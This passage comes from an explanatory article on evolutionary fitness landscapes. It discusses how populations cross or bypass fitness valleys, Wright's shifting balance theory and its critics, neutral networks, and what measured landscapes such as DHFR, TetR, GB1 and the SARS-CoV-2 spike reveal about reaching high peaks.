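where Γ is proportional to the product of the two mutation rates along the valley. The population size at which crossing becomes common is therefore roughly proportional to 1/μ². A valley with one more intermediate needs a population proportional to 1/μ³.

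This compares one uphill mutation with one valley, but real genotypes have many more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. The gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours and about 4.5 million genotypes two mutations away. Weissman and colleagues point out that if even a small share of those pairs were beneficial, large populations might routinely gain them while simpler improvements were still available. They cite a study by Shih and colleagues in which this seems to have happened in a surface protein of influenza A. But nobody knew what share of double mutants was beneficial. The crossing rate also grows only with the square root of the number of second mutations that could complete the crossing from the same neutral intermediate, so having 100 of them instead of one would make it 10 times as fast.

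### Wright's shifting balance

Wright wanted the advantages of small populations without giving up the large species. Small populations can drift across valleys, but they also accumulate harmful mutations and find few helpful ones. That is why his theory needs many of them within one species. Geneticists call these partly isolated local populations demes. As Coyne and colleagues set it out, the shifting balance has three phases:

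1. Drift takes a deme down from its peak and across a valley.
2. Selection within the deme takes it up the new peak.
3. Demes on higher peaks send out more migrants, which bring other demes over to those peaks until the whole species has followed.

In 1978 Wright called this process "the principal basis for evolution" in species that reproduce only sexually. He never produced a mathematical analysis that covered more than one phase at a time, which matters because each phase has its own requirements for deme size and migration between demes.

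Coyne and colleagues accept that drift can take a deme across a valley, but only if the valley is shallow or the deme is very small. In the simplest sexual case, organisms with two different copies of a gene have fitness 1 − s, while those with two matching copies have fitness 1. The rate at which a deme of size N switches from one matching type to the other falls roughly as e^(−Ns) and is typically minute once Ns is above 10. A deme of 1,000 would thus be very unlikely to cross a valley caused by a 1% disadvantage. Sudden population crashes do not help much. Even after the most severe bottleneck, a trait affected by many genes usually has only about a 5% chance of drifting far enough to matter, unless the new peak was already close.

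They mainly criticise the third phase. An allele that is helpful everywhere can spread from a few migrants because selection favours every copy. A new peak cannot spread this way, because the migrants that carry its combination of alleles arrive as a minority, mate with the locals and have offspring with genotypes in the valley. Selection favours the new combination only once it is locally common.

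Where populations on different fitness peaks meet, a band of unfit hybrids forms between them. If one peak is higher, the band tends to move into the territory of the population on the lower peak, as Wright's theory requires. But the band can stall where the population thins out or organisms travel less. In a species divided into separate demes, selection alone does not spread the new peak if the fraction of migrants per generation is smaller than the strength of selection, yet the first phase of Wright's theory requires that kind of isolation.

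Wright's idea that fitter demes would export more migrants does not fix the argument. Fitter organisms do not always live at higher densities, and where they do, the extra migration adds very little to the spread of the peak unless selection is very strong.

Models by Lande and by Barton and Rouhani gave the third phase some theoretical support. In these models, demes that had switched to a higher peak sent out migrants that made neighbouring demes more likely to switch, and this chain reaction greatly magnified small differences in fitness. It worked best when selection and migration were both intermediate. Too much migration lets the old type swamp the new one before it can establish itself, and strong selection in large demes makes switches too rare to matter.

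Even then, the chain reaction spreads only one peak shift. Wright had hoped to explain complex adaptations, whose parts might become established in different demes. But when those parts meet at low frequency in a third deme, recombination separates them before selection can favour the combination.

The shifting balance theory had gaps, and there was little evidence for it either. Breeders and experimenters had not obtained a greater response to selection in subdivided populations than in one large population. Coyne and colleagues knew of no adaptation in nature that required passing through less fit intermediates, except possibly in RNA molecules. They concluded that the shifting balance was not an important explanation of adaptation.

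Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998. They offered "a synthetic perspective on the two theories" in light of newer research and defended the components of Wright's theory separately, without answering each objection. The critics were not persuaded, and answered that showing each phase can happen is not evidence that all three happen together in one species.

The critics have the stronger case. The first phase needs isolation and the third needs contact, so finding each in a different species does little to support the theory as a whole. But the two sides were partly addressing different questions. The critics asked whether the shifting balance explains much of the adaptation we see, while its defenders asked whether the processes in it are real and worth studying. Coyne and colleagues also argued that Wright's claim about how common the process is cannot be tested. If they are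 right, the lack of clear examples counts for less than it seems to.

### Subdivision without sex

Much of the trouble with the third phase comes from mating between migrants and locals, which does not occur in asexual organisms. If a bacterium with the genotype AB arrives in a deme of ab bacteria, all its descendants are AB (barring new mutations), so the fitter type can spread from a single migrant.

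Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, calculated how much subdivision speeds up valley crossing in an asexual population. In their model, the demes are identical and migrants can move between any two. At best, the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest deme. They found that subdivision speeds up crossing significantly only if the isolated demes are small enough to cross by fixing the harmful mutation.

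The waiting times in the table show why. A single population of 10,000 takes about 700,000 generations to cross. If it is split into 100 isolated demes of 100, each deme takes about 240,000 generations on average, but the first to cross needs only about 15,000. If its descendants then spread to the other demes, the species has crossed almost 50 times sooner. Splitting a population of 100,000 into 10 demes of 10,000 doesn't speed up the first crossing, because each deme tunnels at a tenth of the rate of the undivided population.

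The 50-fold gain is a best case. Migrants from demes still at ab can wipe out the harmful mutation in a deme that is about to fix it, so migration has to be rare, but it also has to be frequent enough for AB to spread to other demes. Asexual populations therefore still face Wright's conflict between isolation and contact, though in a milder form.

Disease-causing microbes live in subdivided populations because each infected host carries its own. Only a few microbes usually pass from one host to the next, so every transmission is a bottleneck. In the simulations of *Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys* (2022), long chains of transmission helped pathogens cross long, deep valleys, because a less fit type that had a host to itself faced little competition. Low transmission was an advantage only for such valleys, while high transmission was better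 for short ones because more infections meant more microbes and more mutations.

### The best population size

A small population may also reach a higher peak than a large one without crossing any valley, because drift affects which uphill path it takes. In Handel and Rozen's model (*The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, 2009), large populations adapted faster on every landscape. But they tended to fix the most advantageous mutation available, so nearly all of them followed the same few paths, which on a rugged landscape often ended on a low peak. Small populations fixed a wider range of helpful mutations, so some avoided the low peaks, although they took longer to climb.

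Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, measured the height of the first fitness peak reached by populations that start from a random genotype and fix one mutation at a time. In many landscapes, this height was greatest at a finite, fairly small population size rather than in the limit of very large populations. Whether small size was an advantage depended on which peaks were easy to reach. Average fitness after a very long time, by contrast, increased with population size.

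Simulations on measured landscapes give similar results. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026) covers three *E. coli* proteins that switch many genes on and off by attaching to short stretches of DNA, and it treats stronger regulation as higher fitness. For each protein, less than 3% of all peaks were high. Drift helped simulated populations reach these high peaks, while competition between different beneficial mutants made this less likely.

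Engineers exploit the same trade-off in simulated annealing, a search method. In the version Coyne and colleagues describe, a program makes a random change to its current solution and always keeps an improvement. If the change lowers the score from W to W′, the program keeps it with probability (W′/W)^(2N), where N corresponds to population size. For a change that is 1% worse, this probability is about 13% when N is 100 and about two in a billion when N is 1,000. The program starts with a low N, so that it can explore the whole landscape, and raises it gradually. If N rises slowly enough, the program is certain to find the best solution. Nothing makes a natural population follow this schedule, which would require it to crash and slowly recover for every new adaptation.

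### Changing environments

So far the fitness values have been fixed, but a change in the environment can temporarily remove the valley. Suppose a run of dry years raises the fitness of Ab from 0.98 to 1.02, while ab stays at 1.00. Mutation A now spreads by ordinary selection. When the rains return, the population is at the bottom of the valley, and from there it is more likely to gain B than to lose A. If it gains B, it reaches the higher peak without drift or tunnelling.

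Selection of this kind was Fisher's alternative to drift. Wright also considered it, and regarded random fluctuations in selection as equivalent to drift. Coyne and colleagues object that if fluctuating selection can drive the shifting balance, Wright's theory becomes indistinguishable from Fisher's. They also cite Michael Whitlock's argument that wherever drift has a reasonable chance of moving a population to a new peak, a tiny change in conditions would let selection move it there. Conditions in nature are hardly ever constant enough to prevent such a change, which weakens the case for drift even where drift could move the population. However, Srivastava and colleagues note in their review that there is much less theory about moving landscapes than about fixed ones.

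Other organisms can also alter the landscape. Coyne and colleagues imagine birds that eat small seeds and more plentiful large seeds. A medium bill handles both sizes badly, so medium-billed birds lose out when specialists on each size are present, and there is a valley between small and large bills. Without the large-billed specialists, the large seeds go uneaten, and a medium bill that can crack some of them may be better than a small one. In that case there is no valley, and selection can enlarge the bill step by step.

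## How populations go around a valley: neutral paths and extra dimensions

Drift and tunnelling take a population through a valley, and a change in the environment can temporarily remove the valley. A population may also be able to go around the valley. It only needs to if it is on a peak, and a genotype with more neighbours is less likely to be a peak.

The earlier count of peaks on House-of-Cards landscapes, where fitness is random, assumed two alleles per site. With L sites and a alleles, a genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours, so

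P(peak) = 1 / ((a − 1)L + 1)

There are aᴸ genotypes, so the expected number of peaks is

aᴸ / ((a − 1)L + 1)

At 20 sites, going from two alleles to the four DNA letters lowers the share of genotypes that are peaks from one in 21 to one in 61, but raises the number of peaks from about 50,000 to about 18 billion. Pahujani and Krug think this count in a sense resolves the dispute between Fisher, who expected peaks to be rare, and Wright, who expected a great many.

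Still, the count leaves out the routes between genotypes, and a population's prospects depend on them. It is also based on the assumption that no two genotypes are equally fit, although many mutations make little or no difference to fitness.

### Neutral networks

In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that proteins can evolve by natural selection only if a series of single changes can lead from one working protein to another without producing a useless one along the way. He compared this to a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and must make a real word at every step, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE.

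Genotypes of equal fitness connected by single mutations form a neutral network, and a population can drift along it. In a population of N organisms, neutral mutations arise Nμ times per generation, where μ is the neutral mutation rate, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over. The population therefore fixes μ of them per generation whatever its size. Crossing a valley, by contrast, depends heavily on population size.

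Whether the path is level depends on what counts as fitness. *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space* replays the word game using each word's frequency in print as its fitness. WORD is more common than WORE, so the first step now goes downhill. WERE, which lies on some of the direct paths to GENE, is so much more common than the other words that a population would probably get stuck there. Exact neutrality may be rare in biology too. Krug and Oros note that even DNA changes that leave the protein the same are not strictly neutral. Drift can override these fitness differences if they are well below 1/N.

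Computer models of RNA folding gave the idea a firmer basis. In these models, the phenotype (the trait that selection acts on) is the shape the RNA folds into. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. Srivastava and colleagues write in their review that such models also commonly have most phenotypes within a short distance of any genotype.

Metabolism has similar networks. In *High-Dimensional Adaptive Landscapes Facilitate Evolutionary Innovation*, Wagner represents an organism's metabolism as a list of more than 5,000 known chemical reactions, each present or absent. The phenotype is the set of carbon sources on which the organism can live. Wagner and his colleagues started from one metabolism and added or removed one reaction at a time, keeping only changes that preserved the phenotype. They could reach metabolisms that shared fewer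 than a quarter of their reactions with the original and still lived on the same carbon sources. The neighbours of these distant metabolisms could live on different new carbon sources from the neighbours of the original, so a population that drifts along the network can reach innovations that were not available where it started.

The House-of-Cards count also works for whole networks. In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) gave each phenotype a random fitness and treated each connected neutral network as a single point. If the genotypes around a network have ε different phenotypes, the network is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1), so a network bordering 99 other phenotypes is a peak one time in 100. Larger networks tend to border more phenotypes, which makes large networks of low fitness unlikely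 to be peaks. The formula agreed closely with simulations on nine models, including models of RNA and protein folding.

*How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises the good objection that these networks depend on spare parts, which selection may remove. In one of Wagner's examples, circuits of 16 logic gates evolve easily, but circuits of four gates do not, because too few changes to them are neutral. If keeping each gate reduced fitness, selection might trim the circuit to its minimum and leave it stuck. For metabolism, Wagner answers that reactions which do nothing in one environment are necessary in another. According to the post, this is probably not enough, because selection averaged over environments would still remove whatever the organism doesn't currently need.

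### Holey landscapes

The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets simplified the landscape further by making each genotype either viable, with probability p, or lethal. According to *Adaptive landscapes across multiple scales* (Srivastava, 2024), this "holey" landscape showed that ridges in many dimensions can lead around valleys.

The argument comes from percolation theory, the mathematics of when random open spots join into a connected path. If a fraction p of genotypes are viable and each genotype has n neighbours, on average pn of those neighbours are viable. Chains of viable genotypes soon end when pn is below 1, but when it is above 1, many viable genotypes join into one network that extends through the whole space. The threshold is therefore about p = 1/n. On a flat grid where each square has only four neighbours, about 59% of squares must be open before a path can cross it. For a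 gene of 1,000 letters, with 3,000 neighbours per sequence, the threshold is only about one sequence in 3,000. If one sequence in 1,000 is viable, each has three viable neighbours on average, and about 94% of the viable sequences belong to the same network.

The same argument applies to high fitness as well as survival. On a House-of-Cards landscape, take the fittest 0.1% of these sequences and treat all others as holes. About 94% of the fittest sequences are again connected, so a ridge of high fitness runs through the landscape even though fitness is random. Fitness still varies slightly from one step to the next, so a population can wander along the ridge only if drift can override these differences.

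Gavrilets used the model to explain how new species form. Two populations can drift to distant parts of the same network until their hybrids have low fitness, even though neither population has crossed a valley.

### The extra-dimensional bypass

A route around a valley may also go uphill all the way. Conrad (1990), in *The geometry of evolution*, called such a route an extra-dimensional bypass. Two genotypes may be separate peaks when only certain sites and alleles can vary, but adding one more site or allele can turn the lower peak into a saddle with an uphill path.

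In the two-site valley between ab and AB, suppose the first site can also carry a third allele, A′, or a third site can change from c to C.

| Route | Genotypes | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ab → Ab → AB | 1.00 → 0.98 → 1.05 |
| Through a third allele | ab → A′b → A′B → AB | 1.00 → 1.01 → 1.03 → 1.05 |
| Through a third site | abc → abC → AbC → ABC → ABc | 1.00 → 1.01 → 1.02 → 1.03 → 1.05 |

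Both bypasses end at the original higher peak, and the extra mutation has disappeared by then. Someone who compared only the first and last genotypes would conclude that the population had crossed a valley. (Extra parameters can open similar routes between solutions in neural networks.)

Conrad thought bypasses were essential because he expected a path that needs two mutations at once to be about 10 billion times slower than a path of single steps. His estimate is fair if the intermediate is lethal, but far too pessimistic for shallow valleys, which large populations can tunnel through.

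In Conrad's account, extra dimensions open paths between peaks but also make peaks less likely to exist. An organism has to remain stable when its surroundings disturb it, and a randomly connected system becomes less likely to be stable as it gains parts and interactions. Conrad's solution was redundancy. If several parts do similar work through many weak interactions, most mutations change the organism only slightly, and it can still withstand disturbances. Conrad contrasted this with ordinary computer programs, in which a random change to the code is hardly ever acceptable. The argument was theoretical, and Conrad had no measured landscape on which to count the bypasses.

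### Bypasses in a real protein

GB1 is a 56-amino-acid piece of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) studied all 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four of its sites. They selected the variants that bound antibodies in a test tube and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its share of the mixture. Only 2.4% of the variants had higher fitness than the natural protein.

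They first considered direct paths, in which every mutation brings the protein closer to its destination. In 29 cases, a variant with all four amino acids changed was the only peak among the 16 combinations of old and new amino acids. In each case, the four mutations could occur in 24 orders, and between 1 and 12 of those orders went uphill at every step.

Then they sampled 100,000 pairs of mutations from the whole landscape and found reciprocal sign epistasis in about 20,000. A third amino acid at one of the two sites provided a bypass in more than 40% of these valleys, and a mutation at another site provided one in fewer than 20%. The second kind may have been rarer partly because only two other sites could vary, which allowed 38 possible detours per valley. Varying all 54 other sites of the protein would allow 1,026.

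The landscape had 30 peaks, compared with about 2,080 expected on a House-of-Cards landscape of the same size. Fifteen peaks had higher fitness than the natural protein. With direct paths alone, 34% of the variants had accessible paths to all 15, and allowing indirect paths raised this to 93%.

Simulated populations often used the third amino acids. When they always took the best available mutation, neither the old nor the new amino acid was the final one in 17% of their steps. When they took a random helpful mutation, this figure was 59%.

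Wu and colleagues had to estimate the fitness of 6.6% of the variants with a statistical model, and errors in those estimates could create or remove peaks. They also let any amino acid change into any other, but only about a third of these changes are possible with a single DNA mutation. When they allowed only those changes, fewer variants were reachable, but indirect paths still made a substantial difference. They picked four sites that interact unusually strongly, which probably made the test harder, at least for direct paths. However, they measured binding and stability in a test tube, and mutations could affect the fitness of a whole bacterium differently.

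### When long uphill paths exist

Four sites are too few to show whether uphill paths can connect genotypes hundreds of mutations apart. Theorists have worked out the answer for House-of-Cards landscapes.

Rank all genotypes by fitness from 0 to 1, and let β be the difference in rank between the start and the end of a path. A path of ℓ steps passes through ℓ − 1 genotypes on the way. All of these must lie between the two ends in fitness, which has probability β^(ℓ − 1), and they must come in rising order, which has probability 1/(ℓ − 1)!. Two genotypes that differ at ℓ sites have ℓ! direct paths between them, so the expected number of accessible ones is

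ℓ! × β^(ℓ − 1) / (ℓ − 1)! = ℓβ^(ℓ − 1)

For 100 sites, this is 100 if β = 1 but 0.003 if β = 0.9. Long direct paths are therefore likely only if they start at one of the least fit genotypes and end at one of the fittest.

Indirect paths make distant genotypes much more accessible. Fitness is less likely to rise at every step of an indirect path because the path is longer, but there are vastly more indirect paths than direct ones. For long genotypes, the probability that at least one accessible path exists jumps from near zero to near one when β passes a threshold. The following thresholds are for two genotypes that differ at every site.

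| Alleles per site | Threshold for β | Chance of a path from a random start to the fittest genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.631 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.509 | 49% |
| 20 | about 0.16 | about 84% |

The first three thresholds are from Krug and Oros, and the last, for the 20 amino acids, is from *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019). The paths need not be extremely long. Near the threshold, they have about 1.25 times as many steps as a direct path when there are two alleles, and about 1.8 times as many when there are four.

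More alleles help because a site can mutate to an allele that belongs to neither the starting genotype nor the final one. How much this helps depends on which alleles can mutate into each other. For amino acids, the genetic code's limits on mutation barely change the threshold. But if the alleles are copy numbers of a gene, they change by only one at a time. With three or more possible copy numbers, long genotypes have no accessible path from the lowest number at every site to the highest, however large the difference in fitness.

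### Fewer peaks can mean fewer paths

Smoother landscapes are not always easier to climb, as shown by the NK model, in which each site interacts with K others. A simple case has 100 sites with two alleles each, grouped into 50 interacting pairs. Each of a pair's four allele combinations has a random fitness contribution, and total fitness is the sum over all pairs.

A pair has 4/3 peaks on average, so the landscape has about (4/3)⁵⁰, or 1.8 million, peaks. A House-of-Cards landscape of the same size has about 10²⁸. A population that starts at the genotype differing from the fittest one at every site has to climb within all 50 pairs to reach it. In one pair out of three, the starting combination is the second best of the four, so both single mutations are harmful and the way is blocked. The chance that all 50 pairs are open is (2/3)⁵⁰, or about one in 640 million. On the far more rugged House-of-Cards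 landscape, the chance of an open path is about 12% for long genotypes.

The valley in each pair is the same whatever alleles the other 98 sites carry, so no mutation elsewhere can provide a bypass. On a House-of-Cards landscape, a mutation at any other site gives the pair four new fitness values, which may remove the valley. Krug and Oros report that most common versions of the NK model block long paths as these pairs do if K stays fixed as the number of sites grows. The average number of accessible paths is misleading here. Few landscapes have any, but those few have so many that the average grows enormously with the number of sites.

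Rough Mount Fuji landscapes add an overall slope to random fitness values. The slope both reduces the number of peaks and opens paths. For any slope, however gentle, the probability of a direct accessible path from the far end of the landscape to the reference genotype approaches one as the number of sites grows.

A landscape can even have more peaks than a random one and still be easy to climb. Suppose each of 20 mutations makes an organism slightly taller by the same amount, and the best height requires exactly ten of them. The 184,756 genotypes with exactly ten mutations are then all peaks, almost four times as many as on a House-of-Cards landscape. An organism with none of the mutations can reach any of these peaks by gaining that peak's ten mutations in any order.

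This is an extreme case of a more general result. If a mutation never helps more when other mutations are already present, every peak is accessible from the unmutated genotype along all direct paths. This is because removing any mutation from a peak lowers fitness, so that mutation helps when the peak's other mutations are present. It must help at least as much when some of them are missing, so adding it is an uphill step at any point on the path. Experiments have often found that helpful mutations bring diminishing returns, but nobody knows how many real landscapes meet the strict condition.

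The number of peaks therefore does not reliably predict whether a population can reach higher fitness. Whether a valley persists when other sites change matters more.

### Why an open path may go unused

On House-of-Cards landscapes with four alleles and long genotypes, an average peak's adaptive basin contains about 53% of all genotypes, according to the review by Srivastava and colleagues, so an average genotype has accessible paths to about 53% of all peaks. Billions of peaks are within reach, so having a path to the highest one doesn't mean a population is likely to reach it.

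Adding alleles can even hinder adaptation. In a 2023 study of Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, Malvika Srivastava and colleagues found that more alleles per site created more accessible paths to the highest peak. But paths to other peaks multiplied faster, so a smaller share of the accessible paths from the far end of the landscape led to the highest one. In a thesis, Srivastava concludes that extra alleles hinder adaptation on landscapes where neighbours have similar fitness and help it where fitness is random. In three measured protein landscapes, which lay between these extremes, extra alleles made no significant difference. GB1 does have bypasses, but we can't infer from their number alone how much fitter populations become by using them.

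Neutral networks can also delay a population. A plateau may have an exit to higher fitness, but if the plateau contains an enormous number of genotypes, a drifting population may take a very long time to find the exit. Biologists call such a plateau an entropic trap. Srivastava simulated evolutionary walks in Biomorphs, Richard Dawkins's toy model in which a few genes determine the shape of a branching figure. On average, 68% of the walks ended on local peaks. The other 32% were still going after a million steps and were counted as lost on a plateau.

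A population can also settle on a common phenotype before it finds a better one. The review describes simulations by Schaper and Louis of populations on a large RNA neutral network that bordered two fitter shapes. Mutations produced one of these shapes much more often than the other, and the common shape could take over the population even when the rare one was fitter. Large neutral networks thus give a population access to many new phenotypes but also influence which it finds first. A plateau is still easier to leave than a local peak, since a population can leave it by neutral drift and one helpful mutation.

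## What large measured fitness landscapes show

The 2006 study of the resistance enzyme covered 32 genotypes. Researchers can now make hundreds of thousands of variants of a short stretch of DNA, put them into bacteria and measure them together. This lets them count the peaks on a real landscape and simulate how populations would climb it. In the best-known survey, three-quarters of simulated populations reached a high peak, even though most peaks were low. In other surveys, only 10–20% reached a high peak.

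### An enzyme with 514 peaks

*E. coli* needs the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR) to grow, and the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks it. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine neighbouring letters of the DHFR gene, which encode three amino acids and have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations. They grew the bacteria in a sublethal dose of trimethoprim, sequenced the gene before and after, and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its share of the population. This gave fitness values for 99.7% of the combinations.

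The enzyme hardly worked in about 93% of the variants. Papkou and colleagues kept a broken variant only if a single mutation could turn it into a working one, which left a connected network of 135,178 genotypes with 514 peaks. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the natural gene, and 74 gave at least 100 times the natural gene's resistance.

They then simulated a million adaptive walks from random genotypes, and 76.5% ended on a high peak. Simulations that included competition between mutants gave 73%. The typical high peak had an adaptive basin of 69% of all genotypes, while the typical low peak had a basin of only 28 genotypes. Almost half of the genotypes had accessible paths to all 74 high peaks, and on average a thousand walks from the same genotype ended on about 30 different high peaks. Chance therefore had a large effect on which high peak a population reached, but a much smaller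 effect on whether it reached one.

The high peaks are easy to reach largely because they all have aspartate or glutamate as the second of the three amino acids. These two are chemically similar and have similar DNA codes. Most walks to a high peak began by acquiring one of them, and from there many short uphill paths led to the top. Detours around valleys did little to make the peaks easier to reach.

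Papkou and colleagues thought a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as this one. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, found a mistake in that comparison. It used the chance that a random genotype is a peak, 1 in 28, but a working variant is more likely to be a peak because many of its neighbours are broken. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of the working variants, they got about 1,487 peaks. The real landscape has only a third as many, so the easy climb is less surprising than it first seemed.

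Leaving out most of the broken variants could also have made high peaks look easier to reach. When Li and Zhang included them, the number of peaks rose to 4,055, but 69% of walks still ended on one of the highest 14% of peaks.

### Binding sites with thousands of peaks

TetR is a bacterial protein that switches genes off by attaching to a short DNA sequence, its binding site. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) varied eight letters of this site, which gives 65,536 combinations. They placed each variant next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that bacteria glowed less when TetR bound more strongly. Then they sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced the binding sites in each group.

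The reliable data covered a connected network of 17,765 variants, of which 2,092 (12%) were peaks. About 30% of the pairs of mutations showed reciprocal sign epistasis, compared with 12.5% in DHFR. Only 58 peaks switched the gene off more strongly than the natural site, and about 20% of simulated walks ended on one of them.

In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, the same researchers applied this method to three other proteins, CRP, Fis and IHF. The table compares the landscapes. For the binding sites, a "high" peak is a site that regulates more strongly than a natural reference site.

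| Landscape | Genotypes analysed | Peaks | Average number of peaks after shuffling | High peaks | Walks ending on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR | 135,178 | 514 | 1,487 (working variants shuffled) | 74 | 76.5% |
| TetR sites | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 58 | 20% |
| CRP sites | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis sites | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF sites | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 199 | 13% |

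By number of peaks, the CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes are hardly distinguishable from random ones. However, walks on them reached high peaks almost three times as often as walks on the shuffled versions, so the arrangement of fitness values must help in some way that the peak count misses. High peaks made up 2.8% of all peaks for CRP, 7.4% for Fis and 8.1% for IHF. (The paper also gives 0.4% and 0.5% for Fis and IHF, but these figures do not fit its own counts.)

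The term "navigable" overstates how easily populations can evolve strong binding sites in these landscapes, since at least 80% of the simulated populations ended on a site weaker than the natural one. The landscapes of bacterial binding sites may also be unusually rugged. In the better-studied binding sites of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), only about 5% of mutation pairs show reciprocal sign epistasis. Westmann and colleagues suggest that bacterial sites have more interactions because they are about twice as long and often symmetrical.

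### The spike protein and the choice of what to measure

SARS-CoV-2 enters human cells by attaching its spike protein to a receptor called ACE2. Fifteen mutations separate the receptor-binding part of the original virus's spike from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. Moulana and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly nearly all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of these mutations bind to ACE2. The mutations could occur in 15! orders, about 1.3 trillion, but Pahujani and Krug report that none of these orders increases binding at every step. For the resistance enzyme, 18 of 120 orders increased resistance at every step.

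Moulana and colleagues' explanation is that binding was the wrong proxy for fitness. They think Omicron spread because it could overcome human immune defences, so a mutation that weakened binding could still have raised fitness by helping the virus evade them. This is plausible, but binding data alone cannot show that fitness rose at every step. The result also covers only direct paths.

Li and Zhang counted 135 peaks in the spike landscape, compared with about 2,042 after shuffling, so it is not especially rugged either. They also found that walks reached high peaks relatively often. A landscape can therefore be easy to climb even if no direct uphill path leads to one particular genotype.

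The binding-site surveys have the same weakness, because they measured regulation and not fitness. For example, strong repression by TetR helps bacteria when the antibiotic tetracycline is rare, but not when it is always present. Srivastava and Payne (2022), in *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, studied selection for a low or intermediate value of a trait. As with the 20 height mutations, such selection can create many peaks even if the mutations' effects on the trait add up. They found that it usually makes the fitness landscape more rugged than the trait's own landscape. But the local peaks tend to be nearly as high as the highest one, so a population loses little fitness by stopping on one of them.

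The DHFR experiment is better in this respect because Papkou and colleagues measured how fast the variants multiplied, but they did so at only one dose of one antibiotic.

### Simulations of folding molecules

A computer model can assign a phenotype to every genotype. In a study described in a review by Srivastava and colleagues, Greenbury and colleagues (2022) used three biologically realistic maps from genotype to phenotype. They gave each phenotype a random fitness and chose one at random to be the fittest. Features that most genotype-phenotype maps share, such as large neutral networks, made the fittest phenotype more accessible even though fitness was random.

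Greenbury and colleagues also distinguished between whether a path exists and whether populations follow it. They defined navigability as the average probability that an accessible path, which may include neutral steps, connects one phenotype to another. Evolutionary navigability is the average probability that an adaptive walk starting from the first phenotype reaches the second. The two probabilities were similar for functional RNA molecules. In Dawkins's Biomorphs, accessible paths were common, but very few simulated populations reached the target.

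In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) asked whether the chemistry of RNA affects how well it can evolve. Besides pairing G with C and A with U, natural RNA can pair G with U. Four bases allow ten pairing rules, and for each rule they predicted the folded shape of all 4¹² sequences of 12 bases, about 17 million. Because nobody has measured the folding energies for most of the artificial rules, they ranked the shapes by how often each is the most stable option in natural RNA, and assigned each sequence the highest-ranked shape that its pairing rule allowed. For the natural rule, this method reproduced the frequencies of the common shapes well.

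They then gave the shapes random fitness values and simulated evolution. The natural rule was one of the three best, and under each of these three, more than 80% of populations found the fittest shape. A rule's success depended partly on how many genotypes were local peaks.

This doesn't show better performance than the 76.5% for DHFR, because the method predicted only 36 different shapes for natural RNA, and many sequences can fold into the same shape, so the set of target sequences could be enormous. The results of the simulations also depended heavily on what was given random fitness values. When Li and Zhang assigned them to individual genotypes instead, only about 25% of walks reached even the highest 14% of peaks.

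### Large basins do not guarantee arrival

Papkou and colleagues suggested that populations reach high peaks so often because those peaks have large adaptive basins. Li and Zhang tested this explanation on DHFR and five other measured landscapes, including the GB1 protein and the spike. In all six, higher peaks had larger basins. But the share of walks that ended on the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%.

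The lowest share came from a sea anemone's fluorescent protein, even though it had the strongest correlation between peak height and basin size, at 0.97. This can happen because a genotype in a high peak's basin may have many more paths to lower peaks, and the correlation is calculated without counting those paths.

Li and Zhang consider ruggedness much more important than the correlation between peak height and basin size. In simulated Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, ruggedness had about 63 times as much influence on the outcome. They also compared each measured landscape with a simulated one of the same size and a similar proportion of peaks. Walks on the measured landscape reached high peaks about as often as walks on the simulated one, or less often. They concluded that the DHFR result was to be expected from the landscape's size and ruggedness, and was not evidence of a general ability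 to evolve.

The case against basin size as an explanation is convincing, but ruggedness does not explain everything either. The full DHFR landscape is more rugged than the fluorescent protein's, in that 1.6% of its genotypes are peaks compared with 0.9%, yet walks on it reached the highest 14% of peaks more than twice as often. The comparison is rough because the landscapes differ in their numbers of sites and alleles, but a reversal this large would be unlikely if ruggedness mostly determined the outcome in real molecules.

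### False peaks from missing data and noise

A genotype looks like a peak if none of its fitter neighbours has been measured. This is a serious problem for the TetR survey, which has reliable data for only 27% of the possible genotypes. Each variant has 24 neighbours, but on average only about eight of them were measured. On a complete random landscape with 24 neighbours per genotype, 4% of genotypes are peaks. On the shuffled TetR landscape, which has the same gaps as the real one, 15% appear to be. If the gaps inflated the real count by the same factor, about 3% of the variants are true peaks, rather than the 12% that appear to be.

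Westmann and colleagues respond that the missing genotypes are spread almost evenly over strong and weak binding sites. This makes a bias towards either kind less likely, but a missing genotype could still be an uphill step. Li and Zhang found that removing up to 25% of the genotypes from simulated landscapes hardly changed how often walks reached high peaks. Their result does not cover the TetR data, which lack 73% of genotypes, or the CRP, Fis and IHF data, which lack between 34% and 51%.

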